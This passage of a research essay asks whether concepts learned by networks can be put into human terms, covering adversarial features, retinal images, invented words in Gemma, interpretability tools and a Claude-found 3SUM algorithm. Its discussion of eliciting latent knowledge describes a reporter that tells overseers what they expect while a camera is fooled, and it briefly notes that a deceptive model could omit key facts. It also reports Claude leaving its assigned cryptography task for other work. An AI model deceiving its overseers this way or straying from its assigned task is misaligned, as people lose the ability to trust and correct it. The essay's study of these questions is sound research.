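The adversarial patterns may also be made of more familiar features than their appearance suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap, so that activating one also slightly activates others. This overlap, called superposition, does little harm on ordinary images because few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many together. If a hundred features each overlap with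 the frog feature by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 raises the frog feature by 0.5.

On this account, a pattern that looks like noise could be a mixture of many small changes to features with ordinary names, such as "green" or "smooth". Gorton and Lewis suggest that the mislabelled set works because the alterations contain mixtures of the network's useful features, but they did not test this. In small artificial networks, they showed that more superposition makes a network easier to fool, and that adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, reduces superposition. They had only indirect evidence for a realistic image network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activations more accurately after adversarial training, as one would expect if fewer features overlapped.

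In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two explanations. A small network had to squeeze 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70. The set-up made this result likely, though. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and each attack could change the input by a tenth of its average size, several times a weak feature's highest value. Attacks could therefore easily erase the weak features, and almost any network would stop relying on them. Elimadi suggests testing the idea in real networks with sparse autoencoders.

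Non-robust features also may not be useful for anything except the task that produced them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested them with networks that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Non-robust features were of little use to these networks, while robust ones transferred well. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts specific to one way of training. If a concept has to be reusable, this counts against calling them concepts, though they would still be real patterns in the photographs.

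People are also slightly sensitive to these patterns. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of almost identical pictures and asked, for example, which was more like a cat. One picture had been altered to make networks more likely to classify it as a cat. Participants had unlimited time, and in three experiments with about 390 people each, their choices matched the networks' classifications roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. The effect grew with the size of the alteration. One experiment used the same pattern flipped left to right as the comparison, to rule out a general preference for one sort of noise.

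An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with networks was weak and fell almost to chance after controlling for factors such as superficial colour cues and the choice of images. The studies used different images and questions, so they can both be right. A bias of a few percentage points is far too small for a person to classify photographs with, but it does suggest that people can faintly perceive some non-robust features.

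### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

The hidden patterns in CIFAR-10 have no practical value, since people can recognise dogs and frogs without them. Photographs of the retina are a more interesting case because a network found a difference between men's and women's retinas that eye doctors did not know about. The network, reported by Poplin and colleagues in 2018, told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. The result caught the attention of ophthalmologists, according to *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020).

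Dieck and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had replicated the result. Others have since come close. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that doctors trained, without writing any code, on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The doctors noted that clinicians knew of no distinct differences between men's and women's retinas. The network predicted sex correctly for 86.5 per cent of UK Biobank photographs, with an AUROC of 0.93, and for 78.6 per cent of 252 photographs from a specialist eye clinic. The drop is moderate, so the network had probably learned something about eyes and not just about how UK Biobank takes photographs.

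Many of the errors at the clinic came from eyes with disease in the fovea, the small central area that gives the sharpest vision. Accuracy was 69.4 per cent for these eyes and 85.4 per cent for healthy ones. The study takes this as a sign that the network relies on the fovea. That is plausible, but the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as the patients' age or the clarity of the photographs. A better test would be to cover the fovea in photographs of healthy eyes and see whether accuracy falls more than when an equally large area elsewhere is covered.

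*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* looked for differences between men's and women's retinas in features that eye doctors already know about. It measured the paths of blood vessels, the position and shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the colour around the disc. It combined these measurements using a form of logistic regression and predicted each person's sex from a model fitted to everyone else. In young adults this gave an AUROC of 0.78. In the photographs, women's retinas had more green and blue and a more oval disc, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

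These differences are new relations, the first grade of novelty, because they connect sex with measurements that already had names. The network's success suggested that there was something to find, much as a classifier's accuracy led Pozdnyakov to plot the murmurations of elliptic curves. The researchers did not extract the differences from the network itself.

The scores of 0.78 and 0.97 come from different people and different photographs, so the difference between them can't be treated as the part of the network's knowledge that nobody has named. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 135,667 photographs from a mixed population of patients and reached only 0.80, about the same as the named measurements achieved in healthy-looking data from young adults. To show how much is unnamed, the two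 approaches would have to predict sex from the same photographs.

Even equal scores would not prove that the network uses the measurements. If it relies on colour, for example, shifting the balance of green and blue in a photograph should change its prediction. If its predictions stay accurate and do not change, it must be using something else. Munk and colleagues found that networks did better with three-dimensional scans of the retina, at 0.90, than with photographs. The scans contain depth information that a list of vessel paths and colours leaves out, so the list of named differences is probably incomplete.

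### A new word for a machine's concept

Researchers could at least measure the parts of a retinal image. The concepts inside a language model may be much harder to measure, but the model can use language, so Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for these concepts. People can use a new word to refer to something before they can define it. They can also combine it with ordinary words, as in "give me an answer that is good in the machine's sense, but short".

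The method depends on how a language model reads. The model has a fixed vocabulary, and before doing anything else it replaces each word or part of a word with a vector, a list of numbers that training has adjusted. Hewitt and colleagues add one entry to the vocabulary, give it a starting vector and put it into requests. Each request comes with two answers, a preferred one that has the desired property and a rejected one that lacks it. Training then finds the vector w that does best on these pairs:

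minimise over w the average loss(request containing w, preferred answer, rejected answer)

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so any change in behaviour must come from a single vector, and the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

One new word dealt with length. The researchers asked Gemma, a small open model from Google, to ensure that its answers were between 400 and 600 words long, or between 600 and 1,000. None of its answers fell within the limits. When the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word trained on answers of the right length, many more did.

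The researchers trained another new word to make Gemma's answers more varied. In the test, Gemma had to find a secret number from 1 to 9 by guessing repeatedly. Random guessing would find it within 10 tries 69 per cent of the time and within 40 tries 99 per cent of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20 per cent even after 100 tries. The researchers trained the word on pairs of answers in which the preferred one differed from those already given, and Gemma's guesses then became much more varied.

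Length and variety are human concepts, so these experiments test only whether people can pass a concept to a machine. To test the other direction, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them. They used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as the pairs, which gave them a word for what Gemma scores highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma later scored those answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones.

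In one case, asking for a recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense made Gemma refuse to give one. The researchers learned from this that Gemma often scores its own refusals lowest, which is a small finding about the model. The scores are less informative, because Gemma usually gives a 4. It is unclear whether the new word improved anything or adding "not" only made the answers worse, because we don't have the average score for ordinary answers.

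### Machine-only synonyms

In the follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a newer version of Gemma what its new words meant. They had trained one word on single-sentence answers. When they asked for ten synonyms, Gemma gave the word a made-up origin, as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in its list.

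"Lack" is an odd synonym for "single-sentence", so the researchers checked it by using it in place of the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model from Google, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems unrelated to people reading it but has a similar effect on a model.

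They then repeated the procedure for seven properties, with 2,100 training examples for each. They calculated how much of the distance from Gemma's normal answers to the training examples each word or description covered. For example, if normal answers have 42.9 sentences and the training examples have 1.2, a word that reduces the number to 7.0 covers 86 per cent of the distance. The table includes longer descriptions, which another model wrote after reading Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each new word.

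| Property | New word | Best synonym tested | Longer description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | "statement", 86% | 98% |
| Short | 105% | "identical", 58% | 110% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | "nonfunctional", 44% | 76% |
| Flattering | 103% | "unparalleled", 33% | 100% |
| Wrong | 103% | "tiny", 24% | 127% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | "single", 5% | 32% |
| Long | 36% | "voluminous", 24% | 39% |

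The descriptions worked much better than the single words, and usually about as well as the new word itself. Some were easy to understand. When asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma said that such answers showed no understanding of the question, although its training had included only wrong answers and no account of what they had in common. Others were misleading. Gemma described the word for using "like" as calling for a solitary, introspective tone, and that description covered only a third of the distance.

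The check is valuable because it tests whether an explanation works, regardless of whether it sounds right. A person judging by reading alone would reject "lack" and probably accept "detailed" as a synonym for the word that produces long answers, but "detailed" made the answers slightly shorter.

It is less clear that machine-only synonyms reveal a machine-only *concept*. Brevity is a familiar idea, and the only surprise is that the word "lack" makes a model's answers short. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also write something short, so testing people would help establish how specific the synonym is to machines.

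A comparison with random words would help too. The word "record" had no effect on the length of the answers, but "text", which hardly suggests brevity either, cut them to 17.7 sentences, almost as much as "lack" did. Perhaps Gemma gives shorter answers to many odd requests. As with the transfer of adversarial images, the result on Gemini makes a quirk of one network less likely. It is not conclusive, since Google built both models and may have trained them on similar data.

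The follow-up also tested a concept closer to a machine's own. The researchers trained a word on answers to which Gemini gave a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property that people could not easily judge by reading. When the word appeared in a request, 67 per cent of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28 per cent when the request contained five examples instead.

Much of this success may come from brevity. Short answers often had the property, and 63 per cent of the answers to the new word were short. A separate word trained to produce short answers did even better, with 72 per cent of its answers having the property. But when the researchers asked for answers with many numbers, adding the new word raised the share with the property from 10 to 24 per cent without making short answers more common. So the word seems to have captured something besides length, though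 nobody has worked out what.

### How much of a model's state can be put into words

All of these experiments start with a property that someone chose and used to label a set of examples. Two newer tools start from the model's activations and look for the part that can be expressed in language. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes both tools and argues that models may hold representations with no human counterpart.

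A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into a written description, then tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but uses ordinary text instead of a list of active features. If a model is partway through a sentence about rain in Paris, for example, the first half of the autoencoder might write "weather in a French city, with a verb about to follow". The second half turns those words back into a list of numbers. The closer these numbers are to the original activations, the more information the description preserved.

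One way to express the result is

share explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations / error from always guessing the average)

where both errors are squared distances. If the rebuilt activations have an error of 20 and guessing the average has an error of 100, the description explains 80 per cent and leaves 20 per cent unexplained.

The unexplained 20 per cent in this example need not contain any concept. Some of it could be variation that the model never uses. The description may also omit things that are easy to name but tedious to write down, such as the exact wording of the last three paragraphs or the precise strength of each feature. A longer description would reduce this part of the remainder without revealing anything new. The tool may also be at fault, since its first half can miss a familiar idea and its second half can interpret a good description wrongly.

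Researchers could test whether the information a description leaves out matters by replacing the model's activations with ones rebuilt from the description. If the model's predictions stay the same, it was not using the missing information, at least for that text. If they get worse, something useful is missing, but it could be as ordinary as the spelling of a name.

A small remainder would not prove that people understand the model, either. The two halves of the tool learn together, so words in the descriptions could acquire meanings that human readers don't know. For example, "lack" might come to mean brevity, and the tool could then rebuild the activations perfectly while its descriptions misled a human reader. Rewriting the descriptions in other words with the same ordinary meaning would help to detect this, because the reconstruction should get worse if it depends on private meanings.

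Pierucci and colleagues explain that the Jacobian lens instead identifies patterns of internal activity associated with a higher probability of particular words later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. If a pattern makes "umbrella" more likely several sentences later, the lens links the pattern to that word. Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the lens, call these patterns J-space and compare them to a global workspace, a term from theories of the mind for information that is widely available, including for speech.

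J-space is only part of the model's activity, and people can explain some of what lies outside it. For example, a model has to track each word's position in a sentence. That information is easy to describe, though it may do little to make the model talk about word order. Activity can also lie outside J-space because it is an intermediate step, like the carried digits in a long addition. The lens identifies what the model is ready to say, but a feature is untranslated only if people cannot explain it.

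## What each route can and cannot bring out

The cases come from very different subjects, but the same questions apply to all of them.

| Case | Route | Grade of novelty | Check on correctness | Who formed the concept | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of dark-matter halos | Network, then symbolic regression | New relation | Densest halos held out | Network and search program, from variables people chose | Only one simulation |
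| Masses of galaxy clusters | Symbolic regression on known properties | New relation | Over 2,000 other simulations | Search program, from variables people chose | Real telescope data |
| Forces in a dusty plasma | Networks built around Newton's second law | New relation | Two separate estimates of mass | Physicists, from the learned curves | Few experiments |
| Planetary orbits | Fine-tuning, then symbolic regression | None | Comparison with Newton's law | Nobody | Damage from fine-tuning |
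| Slope of a knot | Attribution | New quantity | Proof | Mathematicians | Whether the network computed the slope |
| Murmurations | Weights of simple statistical models | New relation | Over a billion curves, and proofs for related families | Mathematicians | No proof for elliptic curves themselves |
| AlphaZero's chess ideas | Directions in the activations | Teachable concept, if each set of puzzles has one idea | Puzzle scores of four grandmasters | AlphaZero | No control group |
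| Alzheimer's blood marker | Sparse autoencoder and attribution | New relation at most | 25 people from a second cohort | Biologists, years earlier | Small sample |
| Unlabelled protein features | Sparse autoencoder | Untranslated feature | Similar structures in unfamiliar proteins | Protein model | By-products of the autoencoder |
| Patterns in adversarial images | New network trained on altered images | Untranslated feature | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Image networks | No single feature isolated |
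| Sex differences in the retina | Network's accuracy as a clue, then ordinary measurements | New relation | Predictions for people left out of the fitting | Eye researchers | How much of the network's accuracy they explain |

The more novel concepts are harder to verify. Anyone can look for a counterexample to a stated relation or quantity, but researchers can only check AlphaZero's ideas and the unlabelled protein features indirectly, through a student's scores or a model's behaviour.

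People also formed most of the concepts with the best evidence. They already know how to test such concepts, so this doesn't mean that models rarely have concepts of their own. The table can't show how often each route fails, because researchers are more likely to publish successes.

### Choices before the search and choices after it

Both routes depend on human judgement, but at different stages. In equation discovery, people choose the variables, the operations and usually the quantity to explain before the search starts. The resulting equation doesn't depend on the program that found it, so an astronomer who has never seen PySR can test the formula for cluster masses against telescope data.

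Mechanistic interpretability can start without named variables, as when a sparse autoencoder produced 10,240 protein features. But each feature identifies only a pattern in one layer of one network, and it means nothing to a colleague who has a different network. Somebody still has to work out what the pattern represents, and the answer can depend on how that person describes the subject. Vafa and colleagues give the example of earlier researchers who probed a network for the state of an Othello board. They got different results depending on whether they described the pieces by colour or relative to the player about to move, although both descriptions contain the same information.

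Equation discovery fails when the regularity has no short form. The walking time between two addresses follows exactly from a city's street map, but no short formula will give it from their coordinates. Whether a short form exists also depends on the operations available. The single smooth wave that He and colleagues fitted to the murmurations, for example, could not produce the sharp corners in Zubrilina's formula. The search returns its best formula even when every candidate is bad, so a failure can look like a result, as happened with the five formulas for gravity.

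Even when a short law exists, the search for it needs suitable variables. Posner and colleagues observe that equation discovery has succeeded mainly in rediscovering the laws of isolated physical systems, where people already knew which variables mattered.

Features fail when the model has learned a shortcut, like the bird network that associated puffins with clifftops. Further study of the network's internals will not reveal the failure, because the network does use the shortcut.

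### Why the combination works

The knot result used both kinds of method. Attribution narrowed the search, then mathematicians wrote a simple formula and proved a corrected version of it. The dark-matter study followed the same order, but a program wrote the formula and the researchers tested it on held-out halos. The discovery of murmurations also followed this order, if the weights of a simple classifier count as an internal signal.

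The internal signal helps by narrowing the search. Suppose a law involves three of 20 measurements. There are 1,140 ways to choose three, and each would need its own search for a formula. Researchers can use a network that has learned to predict the outcome to choose which three to try. The choice doesn't have to be right, because a wrong one leads to a formula that fails the later test.

Writing down a candidate also separates the claim from the model's flaws, as the dark-matter formula did on the densest halos. A simple candidate is easier to try to disprove. The mathematicians could construct twisted knots that disproved their first conjecture because they could see which quantities it compared.

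Using attribution to suggest candidate concepts and then testing them is much better for rejecting false ideas than for recovering missed ones. If attribution points to something familiar, as it did for the elliptic curves, nobody writes a candidate for the unfamiliar part, and no test can reveal the omission. Features that have no short description are also lost when researchers try to write candidates. The successes are therefore biased towards concepts that are easy to write in human notation, and we can infer little from them about what else the models contain.

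### Does the structure have to go in during training?

Posner and colleagues argue that these difficulties come from how people train models. They explain systems in terms of mechanisms, and define a mechanism as a set of quantities and a rule for how they change. A good mechanism applies to many systems, as gravity applies to planets, moons and tides. Ordinary training rewards only accurate prediction, so a network can use one method for planets and an unrelated one for tides. However good their tools are, someone who interprets that network will find two separate methods rather than a law of gravity.

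They therefore want training to reward explanatory structure directly. In simplified form, a model would minimise

complexity of its quantities and rules + penalty for failing to reuse them + prediction error

added up over many systems. A single law of gravity would add to the first term once, while separate rules for planets, moons and tides would add to it three times. No existing system does all of this. Posner and colleagues list methods that learn the quantities, the rules or the connections between them, mostly in small test environments.

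The physics cases support this view. Cranmer and colleagues, for example, recovered force laws only from networks whose messages they had limited. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier programs that recovered physical laws typically had strong assumptions built in, such as symmetry or a network of interacting objects, though Liu and colleagues made much weaker assumptions for the orbits.

Liu and colleagues also compared a change of design with an increase in scale. They trained small transformers on simple waves, dividing the positions into V bins and using D training symbols, and measured how well the networks learned which bins were next to each other. The unexplained share followed

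1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the data divides the unexplained share by about 2.2, and halving the number of bins divides it by about 2.5. With 7,000 bins, as in the original orbit experiment, the gains from more data slowed markedly. This is good evidence that a small design choice can help as much as a lot of extra data, but it concerns positions, which are much simpler than forces. Posner and colleagues leave open whether larger predictive models might eventually develop explanatory structure without special training.

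Other successes suggest that this structure does not have to be built in. The knot network was an ordinary predictor, and the classifier for elliptic curves was plain logistic regression. ESM-2 was trained only to fill in missing amino acids, yet many of its features match binding sites and other parts of proteins that biologists recognise. AlphaZero's training rewarded winning, regardless of whether a grandmaster could learn its ideas.

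Posner and colleagues could fairly reply that people supplied the explanations for the knots and the elliptic curves, and that a binding site is a category rather than a mechanism. This reply is strong if the goal is a machine that makes discoveries by itself, as theirs is, but much weaker if the goal is for people to learn from a model. A person can use an accurate predictor as a clue even if its internal organisation explains nothing, because a clue only has to lead to something testable.

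Their other claim, that interpretation is about the model and not the world, holds in every case. An account of a network becomes evidence about the world only when someone tests it against the world. But the same applies to a network with explanatory structure built in, because its designers can choose the wrong structure, such as forces between pairs of particles where three interact at once. A preference for simplicity can also mislead, since the first knot conjecture was simpler than the corrected theorem but false.

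Better training also can't supply information that is missing from the data. The single-cell records, for example, lack most of the evidence about gene regulation.

### Asking the model

A third option, available with language models, is to ask the model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* describes one version of this, agentic interpretability, in which the model takes the initiative in a conversation, keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and chooses its explanations accordingly. Afterward, the user should be better able to predict the model.

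In one of its examples, a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can talk finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It sets puzzles slightly beyond the player's current ability, answers questions about them and gradually introduces a new idea. The grandmasters in the real study had no such tutor, which could have told them which positions shared an idea or shown them a similar-looking position without it.

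The example is hypothetical, and it assumes that one system both has the concept and can explain it. AlphaZero plays chess very well but can't use language. The language models that Press and Golubev tested can talk fluently about chess, but they usually failed to identify why a good move was good. Connecting a language model to a strong chess system doesn't by itself solve this, since the language model may invent plausible reasons.

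A model can also be wrong about itself. *Because we have LLMs* acknowledges that models have little insight into why they do well on some tasks and badly on others, and compares them to native speakers who can't state the grammar they use. Gemma's descriptions of its new words were sometimes accurate and sometimes misleading. Such descriptions are useful, but someone has to test each one.

Conversation also covers only what comes up, and a deceptive model could leave out the most important part. The paper therefore recommends examining a model's internals when safety is at stake. It also suggests combining the two methods by altering the model's internals during the conversation and asking the model what changed. If researchers suppress a feature for sacrifices and the model's moves change but its explanation does not, the explanation probably does not describe how the model chooses moves.

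### A proof found by a model

In mathematics, a model can produce something that people can check without trusting its account of itself. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis in October 2026 is an example. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9, the numbers −7, 2 and 5 do. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers, so doubling the length of the list quadruples the work. The hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent below 2.

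The 2026 post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, on two computer scientists' blog Computational Complexity, includes notes from two years earlier on why experts believed 3SUM had no faster method. Many people had looked for one and failed. About 15 to 20 other problems were equivalent to 3SUM, so a faster method for any of them would have given one for all. But no theorem tied 3SUM to a much larger class of hard problems, as one does for the question of whether P equals NP.

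*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Doubling the list now multiplies the work by 3.998, a saving far too small to matter in practice. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead, writing 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) with no human input.

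The proof uses known results to turn 3SUM into many questions about whether two sets have a member in common. The answers are entries in a large table, the product of two matrices, and only some of those entries are needed. Computing the needed entries separately repeats a lot of work, while computing the whole table wastes work on the rest. The new algorithm shares work between the needed entries without filling in the whole table.

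Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, show how the sharing works with a short identity. Part of computing an entry is finding p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, and choose any numbers for the xs and ys. Then

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

where the sum runs over j = 1, 2 and 3. A reader can check this with a pencil. If the ps are 1 and 2, the qs are 3 and 4, and every x and y is 1, the three brackets come to 8, 14 and −5. Subtracting 6 from their total leaves 11, which is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4.

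The xs and ys can be chosen freely, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that six of the seven products that replace the original two also help to compute other entries. The seventh, the subtracted product, is used for only one entry. A block of k × 6^(k−1) entries needs 6^k shared products, or 6/k per entry. With k = 81, this adds up to about 1.07 multiplications per entry on average instead of two, including the subtracted product. Skipping an entry that isn't needed also saves its subtracted product. Repeating the trick on smaller and smaller blocks produces the saving.

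This transfers much more knowledge than a concept vector or a chess move does, and nobody had to look inside Claude to get it. Readers learn why the method works and can use the idea on other problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used it to answer questions about entries that nobody had specified in advance, and to speed up many related calculations.

However, humans had already developed all the ingredients. The identity comes from a 1981 paper by Arnold Schönhage, and Don Coppersmith used it to multiply matrices in 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The discovery is probably closest to a new relation, since it links a known identity to a known problem. King describes an early parallel from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson connected separate publications on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation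 disorder, and proposed a previously unpublished link between fish oil and the syndrome.

The proof also doesn't show how Claude came to try this identity. Claude may have worked through the published identities, or something in its activations may have marked this one as promising. In the second case, that sense of what to try could be a machine-only concept, and the proof would not convey it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams still ask which other identities would work and why some might not. Someone with a general grasp of the idea should be able to answer this, but it is unclear whether Claude could.

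In their rewrite, Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented the algorithm differently, changed its numerical settings and replaced one of Claude's steps with results that experts already knew. Putting the proof in familiar terms made it easier to follow, but may also have removed an unfamiliar way of looking at the problem, if the original contained one. Comparing the two versions would be an easy way to find out.

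A proof can also be correct before anybody understands it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes a related hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. A proof-checking program has verified the result, but the paper's web page is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI had announced its own refutation shortly before. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest possible algorithm, and recommends O'Donnell's for understanding the result.

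Simplifying a proof this way is good evidence of understanding, because it requires knowing which parts are essential. Karingula and Lovett did the same for 3SUM, accepting a smaller saving in exchange. But they developed their version with ChatGPT and a large group of AI agents, so it is hard to tell how much of the simplification reflects human understanding.

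## Are a machine's concepts translatable? The arguments weighed against the cases

Computer scientists could check Claude's 3SUM algorithm, rewrite it and simplify it. It is much less clear that people could do the same with everything useful a model has learned. Philosophers and AI researchers have given general reasons to expect failure, and others have given general reasons for optimism.

Translating a machine's concept can fail because no explanation exists that a person could follow, because one exists but the usual methods don't find it, or because people have several explanations and can't tell which is right. The concept is alien only in the first case, and most arguments for a mismatch between human and machine concepts are about something else.

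### Reporters that repeat what people believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery using a predictor, a network that takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans if it shows the diamond still in place at the end. But under some plans, a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, even though the predictor must have represented the trick somehow to predict the video correctly.

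To get at this information, people could train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond inside the predictor and reports it. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that. The argument runs as follows:

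1. People can train a reporter only on questions they can answer themselves.
2. On those questions, a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers.
3. Unless something else favours one of them, training may produce either.

A reporter can pass its training and still tell people only what they would have believed anyway. If people mislabel some training cases, training favours this kind of reporter, called a human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

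One remedy is to favour simpler reporters, since a direct translator only has to locate the diamond, while a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues reply that the translator may grow with the predictor, while the simulator stays the same size. For example, if the simulator takes 1,000 pages to write down and the translator takes one page for every million parts of the predictor, the simulator is simpler once the predictor has more than a billion parts. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers another remedy, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could get this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a viewer can't rule out.

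Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, so these counterexamples show only that a remedy could fail. Their argument also assumes that a translation exists. People know what a diamond is, and Christiano and colleagues believe that some reporter would be correct, though getting that reporter is difficult.

Their discussion of ontology mismatch comes closer to alien concepts. They describe a predictor that might represent only atoms, while people think about solid objects, though they consider such a deep physical mismatch unlikely. A predictor might also forecast social trends from large-scale patterns without representing what any individual wants. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's categories are neither more detailed nor more general versions of ours and may have no short explanation. Their evidence is that researchers recognise some of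 the computations inside language models but fail to recognise many others. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but not much more.

If the argument about reporters is right, explanations that people find convincing should sometimes fail when tested against the model. This happened with Gemma's description of the new word for using "like", which was readable but reproduced only a third of the word's effect. The better-supported cases avoided this problem because they had checks that didn't depend on how convincing an explanation sounded. The knot theorem has a proof, and Schut and colleagues compared the grandmasters' answers with AlphaZero's moves.

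### Too many translations

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that even translation between human languages has no uniquely correct result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's example of a linguist among people whose language is completely unknown. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then points at other animals and asks "gavagai?" to see when people agree. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an attached part of a rabbit, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so all three translations fit every answer. In outline:

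1. The only evidence for a translation is how speakers behave in observable circumstances.
2. Conflicting translations can fit all of that behaviour.
3. There are no facts about meaning beyond what the behaviour settles.

Quine therefore claimed that no fact makes any one of the translations correct, not that the correct one is hard to find.

Researchers have more evidence about a network than Quine's linguist had about the speakers, since they can examine and alter its activations, but this doesn't quite remove the problem. Suppose interventions confirm that a feature in the bird network responds to beaks. The labels "beak" and "brief stage in the life of a beak" predict the same thing about every photograph, so the choice between them makes no practical difference. But "beak" and "anything orange and pointed" make different predictions, and a photograph of a carrot would help to decide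 between them. Most real disputes about labels are of this second kind, and more experiments can settle them.

Quine's argument also applies to two English-speaking neighbours who understand each other, so it gives no reason to think that a machine's concepts are stranger than a neighbour's. If anything, it implies that a concept has too many translations rather than none.

Quine's student Donald Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate but thought the indeterminacy fairly harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he compared it to measuring temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same day, but they agree on which of two days is warmer, and the overall pattern is what matters. Some differences between descriptions of networks are like this. The graph network that learned the force between springs represented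 it along a slanted axis, and researchers can describe an Othello board by colour or by whose turn it is. In each case, one description converts exactly into the other.

Davidson (1973), in *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme*, went further and argued that there is no basis for believing in profoundly different conceptual schemes, meaning ways of organising experience. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), Davidson associated a scheme with a set of mutually translatable languages, so a truly different scheme would need a language we could not translate. But if every attempt to translate some noises fails, that is evidence that they are not a language, just as a radio signal nobody can interpret is probably static.

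This is a fair challenge to anyone who calls an unexplained feature an alien concept, since the feature could be a by-product of the autoencoder. But the challenge is weaker for networks than for speech, because a network also performs a task with right and wrong answers. The faint patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled images helped a network classify ordinary photographs, so they must carry information about real animals, although nobody has translated them. Philosophers have also objected to Davidson's reasoning about languages themselves. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that the step from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative schemes" depends on an equivocation, and uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples.

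Davidson's approach is more helpful when translation partly succeeds. An interpreter has to work out both what speakers believe and what their words mean, and can adjust either one. If a friend calls a whale a fish, she may have a false belief about whales, or she may use "fish" for anything that swims in the sea. Similarly, AlphaZero may sacrifice pieces because it weighs familiar considerations differently, or because it uses a distinction that players lack. On Davidson's view, there may be no sharp line between these explanations. Even so, we can find out whether studying the sacrifices makes players better in new positions.

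### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that people cannot describe everything in a model. They define a property as any set of a network's possible internal states. The states in which the beak feature is active are one such set, and an arbitrary selection of states is another.

1. If a network has infinitely many possible states, its properties are too numerous to put in a numbered list.
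2. All finite descriptions, in words, mathematics or computer code, can go in a numbered list.

Therefore some properties have no finite description. The reasoning is valid and uses Georg Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members.

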